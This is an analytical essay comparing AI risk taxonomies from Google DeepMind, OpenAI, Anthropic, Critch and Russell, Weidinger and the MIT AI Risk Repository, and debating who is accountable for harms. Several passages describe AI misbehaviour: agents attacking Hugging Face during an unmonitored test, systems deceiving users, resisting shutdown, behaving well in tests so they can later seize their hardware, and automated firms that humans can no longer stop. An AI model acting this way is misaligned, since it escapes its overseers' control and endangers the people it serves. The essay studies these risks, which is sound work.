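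| An employee who wanted a blackout hid the note and told the agent to use the line | Misuse | Restrict access and watch for suspicious orders |
| Every utility ran its lines near the limit to keep prices down, and sparing this line would have burned out a competitor's | Structural risk | Set limits that bind every utility |

The third case is pure misuse only because the employee hid the note. If the agent had read the note and obeyed anyway, it would have knowingly caused harm that its developer opposed, and the case would be both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues allow for such mixed cases and suggest combining the remedies.

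The remedies also overlap. An independent device that cuts the current before a power line overheats would protect the line from a mistaken agent, a misaligned one and a saboteur, unless one of the last two disabled the device. An engineer who could install only one safeguard might reasonably choose this one without first deciding which category of risk is most likely.

Other cases fall between the areas. An agent might unknowingly overload a line a little every day and wear it out over ten years. Ten years of outputs is too long a series to count as a mistake. By the test above, the harm isn't a structural risk either, because changing that one agent would have saved the line. But later in the paper Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that nobody intends and whose causes last so long that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The worn-out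 line meets that description. The flash crash of 2010 passes the earlier test, because no single firm could have prevented it. But it was over in minutes, so it fits the later description only if one counts the years in which automated trading spread.

### The two areas left out

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly because they expect ordinary safety engineering to keep mistakes from causing severe harm. They add that where misuse is plausible, defenses strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop mistakes.

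That is true of some defenses, such as the device that cuts the current, but not of identity checks or searches for suspicious users, because the mistaken grid agent has permission to run the grid and is trying to run it well.

The paper describes two settings in which a mistake might still cause severe harm. An AI system doing scientific research could develop a dangerous technology, such as "mirror life", without recognizing the danger. Scientists have already warned about mirror life, which consists of organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. In the military, competition could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. Known safety practices might work in that case, but competition would keep people from applying them. The paper's reason for setting mistakes aside therefore depends on someone addressing structural risks, which it also sets aside.

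Shah and colleagues consider more capable AI a major part of the solution because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. Greater capability would probably have prevented the advice about glue, but the technician's note would still not have been delivered. More capable systems are also more useful to attackers and harder to supervise, a problem their other suggestions avoid. Governments could ban AI from decisions with extreme stakes, such as using nuclear weapons. Developers could have a separate system verify each action, as the designers of one AI system for cooling data centers did, or introduce AI in stages, as with self-driving cars.

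Structural risks are out of scope because they are hard for a developer to address. Solutions often require new norms or institutions, and people may disagree about what would count as one. In one of the paper's examples, everyone consults the same AI assistant on moral questions, so its values become fixed in society, and developers cannot settle through any training method whether that would be acceptable.

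This is a good reason to leave structural risks out of a technical paper, but a weaker reason for a company not to address them, since companies decide how fast to train, when to release and which laws to support. Shah and colleagues seem to accept this, because they call for common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They also expect their technical work to help indirectly, because governments could regulate with loosely worded rules if developers could reliably train models to follow them.

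### OpenAI's and Anthropic's divisions

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists three categories of failure: human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. An earlier OpenAI statement listed "drastic accidents" instead of misaligned AI.

OpenAI defines misuse as applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, including for censorship and surveillance. This definition doesn't depend on what the developer wants, so a government that used AI to censor its citizens with the developer's approval would be misusing it. Google DeepMind's definition would exclude this case because it only covers uses that go against the developer's wishes.

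OpenAI defines misaligned AI as AI whose behavior does not match the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. The system does not have to know about the harm, so every overloaded-line example except the structural one could count as misalignment, including the one in which the agent never received the note. This definition leaves little need for a separate category of mistakes. But it groups systems that lack information with systems that work against their overseers, and the two need different remedies.

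Societal disruption covers inequality, social tension, changes in dominant values and the chance that authoritarian countries will overtake democratic ones. These are mostly effects, so mass unemployment would belong here whether a race between companies or one company's decision caused it. Google DeepMind's counterfactual test might separate those two cases.

"The Adolescence of Technology", an essay published on January 26, 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, divides the risks of AI into five kinds (Kahn, 2026). Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do, and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. He calls the first three dangers "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" (quoted in Gizmodo). The fourth is economic disruption,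 and the fifth is the indirect effects of very fast progress.

Autonomy risks correspond roughly to misalignment. Amodei's scheme differs most from the other two in splitting misuse by purpose. According to Quartz, the destructive kind concerns individuals, particularly in biology, and the other kind concerns states, especially authoritarian ones. The split makes sense if the aim is to find remedies, because a developer can close a terrorist's account, but closing accounts would achieve little against a large state that can train its own models. Amodei's proposals include export controls, which would make that training harder.

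The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that the essay he is responding to plays down the central danger, partly by using the term "autonomy risks". The term is mild, and autonomy, unlike misalignment, is something customers want from an AI agent, so a reader could easily miss that the category includes AI turning against people.

### Thresholds that trigger action

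These divisions explain how companies think but don't commit them to anything. The companies make their commitments in separate frameworks, which state how capable a model must be before the company has to respond. The April 17 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. Lower "tracked" levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks.

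| Danger | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | Under study |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Exploratory threshold | Outside the framework |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold |
| Getting around human oversight | Tracked level | Under study |
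| Mistakes | None | None |
| Structural risks | Only through AI research | None |

Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment concerns "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The September 2025 version of the company's framework listed misalignment as a separate risk. The 2026 version groups it with AI research. One threshold for AI research is the ability to do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company describes such abilities as a risk factor that could lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. The thresholds do not otherwise cover structural risk.

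The type of risk also determines when safeguards apply. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires them only before releasing a model outside the company, since that is when most attackers would gain access. For misalignment, it also requires them for risky uses inside the company, because the model is already there. It requires neither misuse nor misalignment safeguards for further development, apart from security measures to prevent theft of the model.

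A company that relies on thresholds can act too late if it does not notice that a model is close to one, as OpenAI found. Its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI made monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning (training by reward), which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. The company also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

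Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold measures an ability, so it applies whether a criminal or the model itself chooses the target. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, cybersecurity was the only category in that version that triggered safeguards against misalignment. By late September 2026, OpenAI was saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

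Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has likewise used thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. Amodei's categories of economic disruption and indirect effects don't fit well with thresholds, because no test of a single model shows how many people will lose their jobs.

### Risks that companies can measure and treat

The companies are fairly open about preferring problems they can do something about. OpenAI says it addresses each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today". The Decoder reports that under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Rising inequality might be severe, but it is gradual and not new. It would also be very hard to measure a slow loss of human influence over government by testing a model, even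 though that loss might be irreversible.

Whether a risk can be measured seems to matter at least as much as whether its remedy is technical. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it listed "undermining safeguards" and long-range autonomy as research subjects and set no thresholds for them, because they did not yet meet its criteria. Both are technical problems, and both look relevant to the attack on Hugging Face a year later. Mowshowitz complained at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks.

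OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same update, saying it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The topic returned in a second framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. That framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's 2025 categories were therefore not the only workable choice. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulation, although it calls the research "nascent".

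A company can also address a risk outside its safety framework. OpenAI's June 2026 public policy agenda includes education, deepfakes and the effects of AI on workers. This division is sensible, since engineers cannot write labor law, but a policy agenda lacks the thresholds in a safety framework that can stop a release.

The competition between developers is harder to excuse on these grounds. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* credits Amodei with supporting transparency laws but objects that he treats the commercial race as beyond anyone's control, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Amodei could reply that one company's withdrawal would barely slow the others. That may well be true, and it is why the risk is structural.

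Competition also affects the thresholds. Google DeepMind says its precautions will protect society only if all the relevant companies provide similar protection. Yet when it judges whether a model is safe enough to release, it may take into account that a competitor's equally capable model has few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for one company at a time, but if two companies both use it, each can cite the other's weak safeguards to justify releasing its own model.

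## Sorting harms by who is accountable

When two companies each release a poorly protected model because the other has done so, it is hard to say which of them is accountable for the harm that follows. Critch and Russell made accountability the basis of *TASRA*, their 2023 taxonomy. It covers harm on the scale of a whole society and uses up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI. The first "no" determines the type:

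| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
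| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If all five answers are yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell illustrate the middle types with fiction. In a Type 2 story, a chatbot that helps people talk about stress does well in a six-month trial. Then more than half of people in their twenties start using it. Whole groups of friends get the same advice to distance themselves from whatever is bothering them, and they quit their jobs or leave college together. This effect didn't appear in the trial because the participants didn't include groups of friends.

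In a Type 3 story, a company expects its email assistant to change how people communicate for the better. The assistant learns that people send its suggested replies more often when it makes them nervous about giving offense, and over several years much of the population becomes secretive and distrustful. In the Type 4 story, employees warn their company that nobody is checking whether a profitable automated system benefits users, but the time never seems right for a change. An outside audit finds no fault, because nobody can understand the system and no law requires the company to make it understandable.

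### Harm with no single creator

The 2010 flash crash is a real example of Type 1, since the trading algorithms came from many firms. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

Their main fictional example is the "production web". Competing software companies sell assistants that read a business's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their work, and another version takes over engineering, including improving the assistants. Prices fall, living standards rise, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Companies that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, so almost every company either automates or closes.

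The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they can make deals faster. Eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. Their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. At best, humanity manages to shut them down and endures decades of economic hardship, and at worst it dies out.

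The story passes the counterfactual test for structural risk because a company that kept its human managers would have gone out of business without changing the outcome. Critch and Russell want a regulator for algorithms, modeled on the agencies that test food and drugs. They compare the danger to lead in food, which can damage people's minds over time even though no one would notice the amount in a single meal. They also want an institution that can observe how automated systems interact worldwide, because individual companies may be unable to see the pattern.

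Type 1 also serves as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out. An earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy assumed that the creators of an AI system share one intention, which may be untrue when several systems are involved. But serving as a hedge makes Type 1 partly a category for leftovers. A stock market crash and a gradual loss of the whole economy have little in common except that no one group created the technology behind them.

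### Where misalignment falls

All five questions are about people, so misalignment has no branch of its own. Critch and Russell discuss it mainly under Type 3. A system that learns from its user's approval might trick the user into thinking it is more helpful than it is. One that learns from how much people use it might create problems that make them need it more, which the paper calls racketeering. A system might also try to stop its user from switching it off.

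One remedy is to train the system in an "assistance game", in which it aims to serve a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's behavior. Deceiving the person would then make the system's own information less reliable. Critch and Russell add that designers can still get the game's settings wrong, and that a system might change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

The same misaligned behavior also appears under other types. In another Type 3 story, governments use an AI mediator that settles small disputes but makes their agreements so complicated that they can't manage without it. The Type 4 company's system does much the same to its users, and the main difference is that employees at the company complained. If that system had been a research prototype that spread unexpectedly, the case would be Type 2. The production web's misaligned companies are Type 1. If criminals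 built a system to attack one bank and it attacked every bank, the case would be Type 5 because they meant to harm someone, or Type 6 if a government had built the system instead.

The type therefore gives an engineer little information about what went wrong inside the system. It is more useful to a regulator because it depends on what the creators expected. In this respect the scheme is closer to the law's levels of culpability than to Google DeepMind's four areas.

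### Developers who warned of the danger

Critch and Russell begin their paper with a public statement from May 2023, in which leading AI scientists and executives called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. If a company whose leaders had signed the statement later caused a catastrophe without intending harm, the five questions suggest that the catastrophe would be Type 4, willful indifference, although the paper does not consider this case. A single company would have created the system and expected it to have a major impact, and its leaders, having warned of extinction, could hardly claim to have expected no substantial risk.

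The word "indifference" seems unfair to a company that took expensive precautions, because the third question covers only what the creators expected, not how much they cared. The leaders might say they thought AI in general was dangerous but their own system was safe, which would make the case Type 3. If a race between several companies had produced the technology, the case could be Type 1.

The classification also gives developers an incentive not to investigate or disclose dangers. A developer who never thought about the danger would fall under the milder heading of "worse than expected", while one who studied it and spoke up would be classed as indifferent. Also asking whether the creators took reasonable precautions would separate careful companies from careless ones, though people would disagree about what was reasonable.

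The scheme doesn't account for disagreement among creators. Suppose that three founders put the chance of their next model causing a disaster at 0.1, 2 and 20 percent, and that anything above 5 percent counts as substantial. A disaster would be Type 4 if judged by their average estimate of about 7 percent, but Type 3 if judged by their median estimate of 2 percent. Real companies may be divided in the same way. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. A court can consider separately what Altman and each expert knew, but the scheme's five questions allow only one answer for all of them.

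Harms are also hard to classify when the user who causes them did not help create the AI. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story, extremists make a virus with a startup's leaked model. The startup created the model and meant no harm, so the attack would be Type 3 or Type 4, although it is plainly misuse. Critch and Russell discuss misuse under Type 5 and give the example of a criminal who alters a delivery drone's software to let it carry explosives. That criminal might count as one of the software's creators, but someone who only types a request into a chatbot would not.

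### Users, operators and developers

Critch and Russell ask about accountability openly, but critics object that the categories of cause in other taxonomies can assign responsibility without saying so, often to the wrong party. A clear example is *Astra* (2026), a paper unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name, which has a heading for the "entity responsible" for each risk. That entity is the end user if a harm results from intentional human action, and the AI system if a failure is intrinsic to the design, even though people designed the system.

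Calling a harm "misuse" directs attention to the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the company listed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among the potential causes of his death. OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters, and that the chatbot had pointed to sources of help more than 100 times, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family blames the company for releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. If "misuse" includes breaking a product's rules, it covers much more than using the product to cause harm, and it can shift more responsibility to vulnerable users. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*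 (2026), experts assigned developers the most responsibility for addressing AI risks and users at most a moderate amount.

"Accident" can suggest that nobody was responsible, as Krueger complained. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 definition of accidents with real cases, including the Tempe crash and a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, where a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. They argue that Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished products in public, so the failures were to be expected. They blame inadequate safety measures. For example, Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did.

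Raji and Dobbe overstate their case by writing that the NTSB declared Uber's safety culture the official cause, since the board ranked it below the operator's inattention. But that ranking is an example of a different problem, which Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver.

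Elish's most detailed aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The sensors that measure airspeed froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

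Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands in a certain way. Patients and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. A few selected cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they suggest that the first explanation after a disaster deserves suspicion.

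Dobbe (2025) makes a similar complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* about the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes malfunctions as a source of "unintended" harm even when users mean well. Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a hidden fault, but developers can foresee a type of fault once it is known. Calling the harm unintended may then hide the developer's decision to leave the fault in place.

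### Everybody, or the machine

Structural explanations can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to act on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes responsibility for such risks as diffuse and traditional methods of accountability as inadequate. That may be true of the flash crash, but it is less convincing for a race between a few companies whose leaders can propose agreements, lobby for laws or slow down together.

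Calling an AI "rogue" puts the blame on the machine. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, calls this the mirror image of a moral crumple zone, because the machine shields the people behind it from blame. The paper borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which carries out an engineer's instruction to drivers to slow down after the engineer has gone home. A language model likewise carries the judgments of the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its principles, though training can change those judgments in ways none of them expected. Saying that a model "went rogue" means that it broke a rule people had set, in a situation they had not foreseen.

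Singhal finds the same pattern in California law. The law counts a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls as a critical safety incident if it happens outside of testing and materially increases catastrophic risk. This definition leaves out the people who prompted, deployed or configured the model. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

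The Hugging Face attack gives mixed evidence for this argument. Journalists did write about "rogue" agents, including in Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, but California sued OpenAI itself. Fifteen states had also demanded accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Talk of rogue agents evidently didn't stop officials from looking for the people responsible, and Singhal concedes that the machine absorbs blame "in explanation if not in law".

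Finding those people may still be difficult. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Without internal records, it is much easier for outsiders to describe what the agents did than to find out who decided to run the test without better controls.

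### Whether to build the systems at all

A deeper objection is that these categories presuppose that companies should build such systems, and leave open only how to make them safe. Raji and Dobbe criticize the assumption that designers mean well and cause harm only unintentionally. They cite a contest in which Netflix released customer data so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Customers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. The conflict of interest was there from the start, because the company got better recommendations while its customers bore the risk to their privacy. Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to have a real chance to object, rather than have a few developers and entrepreneurs set its safety requirements.

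The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a related case in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for research that considers AI as part of wider social systems.

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms, arguing that safety depends on where and how people use a system. Pilots can safely rely on imperfect weather forecasts because they get fresh measurements and know how to respond to a surprise. A highly reliable face recognition system can be dangerous if its owner wants to persecute someone. Because a general-purpose model has no particular setting, engineers can't establish that it is safe. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe therefore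 recommends simpler systems or no AI, an option that is easy to miss in a list of ways to repair a model.

This argument is strong when applied to hospitals and power grids but weaker against the categories, because people who use them disagree completely about what to build. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts misalignment first and concludes that AI companies must lose the power to decide whether to go ahead. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues instead that reformers should steer AI toward the public benefit rather than slow it down. A category such as misalignment is compatible with either policy. A taxonomy whose only remedies are better training and monitoring does favor building, and whoever proposes one ought to defend that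 choice.

### Cause and blame

The simplest reply to the objections about responsibility is that identifying a cause need not assign blame. A fire investigator who traces a fire to bad wiring has not cleared the landlord who ignored it. Shah and colleagues can say that an agent was misaligned and still hold its developer responsible. This reply doesn't work for Critch and Russell's taxonomy, which is based on accountability, or for a taxonomy that names the AI system as the responsible entity. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) calls accountability a critical part of the discussion but leaves it out of scope, which is reasonable for one paper but less so if every paper does it.

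We also need categories of cause to choose remedies. If the email assistant makes people anxious because it earns approval whenever they send its suggestions, engineers need to change how it learns. If an outsider has tampered with it, they need better security. Suing the company might give its executives a reason to act, but the engineers would still have to know the cause to choose the right repair. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility to find points for intervention. Separate labels for the cause and the responsible party would serve that purpose better, since engineers may have to repair a model while a court examines the executives' decision to release it.

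Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary and also considers the reply that companies' safety frameworks already assess how people use a model and assign duties within the organization. Singhal answers that the developer still chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are sufficient. This objection is more about who applies a taxonomy than how it is organized. For example, a regulator could keep Google DeepMind's four areas but set its own thresholds and send its own inspectors.

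## Present-day harms and combined catalogues of risk

The harms that Raji and Dobbe wanted companies to answer for had already happened. Researchers at DeepMind likewise began with present harms when they built an influential taxonomy for language models. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gathered risks from academic research, civil society groups and the news, and sorted 21 of them into six areas:

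| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces prejudice in its training text | Stories about Muslims keep turning violent |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous facts | It repeats personal details from a website |
| Misinformation | The model treats a false statement as likely | It mistakes signs of an aneurysm for a hangover |
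| Malicious uses | Someone sets out to do harm with the model | A criminal writes a scam for each victim |
| Human-computer interaction | People talk to the system as if it were human | A user trusts it too much |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Wide use benefits some groups more than others | Jobs get worse |

Only malicious uses require a person with bad intent. In the first area, the model predicts text like the text it has seen, as its developers trained it to do. In one test, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 percent of cases. Like the cleaning robot that breaks a vase, the model does well on an incomplete objective. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the problem largely to the choice of training text.

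They considered the origin of a harm a useful but imperfect guide to fixing it. For example, a model might reveal a person's religion because it memorized a private message, or because it guessed correctly from what the person typed. The victim may not notice any difference, but the developer should distinguish the two cases because they may need different fixes. Removing private data from the training text helps with the first, while the second may require preventing the model from making such guesses at all.

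### Observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger and colleagues labeled a risk "observed" if there was good evidence that it was already occurring, and "anticipated" if researchers had yet to establish that it was. Harmful medical advice was an observed risk. When medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, it answered, "I think you should." An anticipated risk was that a model might work out classified information, such as the worst weakness in NASA's security, by analyzing many documents.

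The team published a revised taxonomy in 2022. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its list of ten observed and ten anticipated risks. Fraud, surveillance and help with cyberattacks were still listed as anticipated. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, now has 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, though this heading also covers faked sexual images, which don't require a language model.

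Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, which ruled out almost all misalignment risks. They discussed "deception", but used the word for any case in which a model's output gives someone a false belief, whether or not the model has an aim of its own.

This was a reasonable limit for a list of problems that developers could work on in 2021. "Several years" was also a fair estimate, since the attack on Hugging Face came five years later. But a company still using the original list would have had no obvious heading for that attack.

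The 2022 revision made fairly small changes, such as listing manipulation by humanlike systems as a separate risk. A 2023 successor covered generative AI more widely, including the risk that AI systems might resist human control. Slattery and colleagues compared the three versions and found that only the last included the risk of AI pursuing its own goals.

### Combining 74 frameworks

By then there were dozens of such lists, and the same word often referred to different problems in different lists. "Privacy" could mean that a model should not leak its training data, or that a government should not spy on its citizens. Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, built the AI Risk Repository to combine all the lists in one database.

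Their search produced 17,288 documents. Two researchers read titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and moved the most promising documents to the front. They stopped once they had met a set of conditions, including 50 irrelevant documents in a row, and left 9,343 unread. The software's first ranking put one paper they already knew was relevant several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different ranking model, which brought it up almost immediately.

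The researchers found 43 frameworks through the search, the reference lists of the papers it returned and advice from experts, and later recommendations raised the total to 74. They excluded documents not in English and those about a single industry or type of risk. They then copied out each risk as presented in its source, which gave 1,725 entries.

To sort the entries by harm, they tried Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy on a sample and changed it wherever something didn't fit. The most common misfits were failures and safety problems of the AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, competition between developers, and weak governance. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

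| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

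Misalignment, which Weidinger's first two versions left out, is now a subdomain of the last domain and accounts for 7 percent of all entries. Structural risk has no domain of its own. Competition between developers and governance failure come under socioeconomic harms, while risks from groups of AI agents come under system failures.

Only some categories in this taxonomy, such as discrimination, are effects, although Slattery and colleagues say that it classifies risks by their effects. A malicious actor is a source, and a race between developers is a risk factor. AI-generated propaganda could therefore go under misinformation or misuse. The researchers put each entry in the one subdomain that seemed most relevant, so a reader who looks only at misinformation will miss some entries on propaganda.

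### Yampolskiy's grid

The repository also sorts the entries by cause, using a scheme that grew out of a much older one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI system becomes dangerous and whether this happens before or after deployment. His grid has eight pathways, illustrated here with his own examples:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
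|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An army builds a robot to kill people | Developers give a system goals that conflict with human values | Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | A system that improves itself develops its own goals |
| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer | A system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray changes one bit in a computer | A system pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

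Yampolskiy thought deliberately malicious AI was the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer could build in every other fault. This shows that such a system could be the worst possible one, but not that anyone is likely to build it or that it would do more total harm than common mistakes.

Misalignment appears in more than one cell of the grid. Badly chosen goals count as a mistake, but a system that later hides those goals belongs under "independently". Yampolskiy accepted that most problems could fit several categories and put each where he thought it most likely to occur.

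Slattery and colleagues replaced his four causes with two separate questions, about who or what causes the risk and whether the result is intentional. They kept his question about timing. Cosmic rays and alien signals ended up under "other", along with the many risks whose cause the original authors had left unclear or attributed to people and AI together. These are the shares among the 1,480 entries that contained enough information:

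| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination, with 18 percent of entries, is harm that a human causes intentionally after deployment. The second most common, with 14 percent, is harm that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment.

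### What "intentional" means for an AI system

Three cases show how the causal questions work:

| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler clones a teenager's voice and asks the grandparents for bail money | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| A company trains a recruitment model on records of biased hiring | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| An AI system behaves well in tests so that it can secure its own hardware once people depend on it | AI | Intentional | After deployment |

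The recruitment case resembles a real one at Amazon that Weidinger and colleagues describe. The company's model marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", because the company had mostly hired men. Engineers corrected that fault, but the bias came back in other forms, and the company abandoned the project.

If an author wrote instead that "the model rejects women", a coder would probably choose AI as the entity and "after deployment" as the timing. Slattery and colleagues followed the original authors' wording, and they recorded AI as the cause in 71 percent of their entries on unfair discrimination and humans in only 13 percent. Those figures partly measure how people write about discrimination, so they can't establish whether the company or its model was responsible.

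The repository defines "intentional" as covering any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including an AI system's own goal. The deceptive system fits this definition because it behaves well in the expectation of gaining control of its hardware. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious or morally blameworthy. Its developers may not have wanted this outcome, in which case the same event is an accident under the 2016 definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

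When the researchers first translated Yampolskiy's grid into their own terms, they matched "independently" with "unintentional". They later decided that their definitions of intent were too vague and rewrote them. Of the final entries on AI pursuing its own goals, 51 percent list AI as the entity and the outcome as intentional, and only 6 percent list AI and an unintentional outcome.

Anyone using the database to study misuse therefore has to check the entity as well as the intent. Intentional harm accounts for 35 percent of all entries, and intentional harm by an AI system accounts for at least 8 percent. The timing of the third case is also debatable, since the system may have acquired its goal in training and acted on it only after release.

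### What the number of entries measures

The MIT AI Risk Repository has no information on how likely or severe each risk is. Each entry is a category from a taxonomy, so the number of entries on a subject depends on how many people write about it and how finely they divide it. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new frameworks added about 600 entries in April 2025, an average of about 67 each, and another nine added about 200 that December, an average of about 22.

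Even the ranking of two subjects can depend on whether one counts entries or frameworks. Risks from groups of AI agents make up 3 percent of entries, and competition between developers makes up 1 percent. But only 7 percent of the frameworks mention groups of agents, while 21 percent mention competition. The rankings differ because a few authors split the subject of groups into many entries. The 1 percent figure is not evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' view that races are the most likely route to catastrophe.

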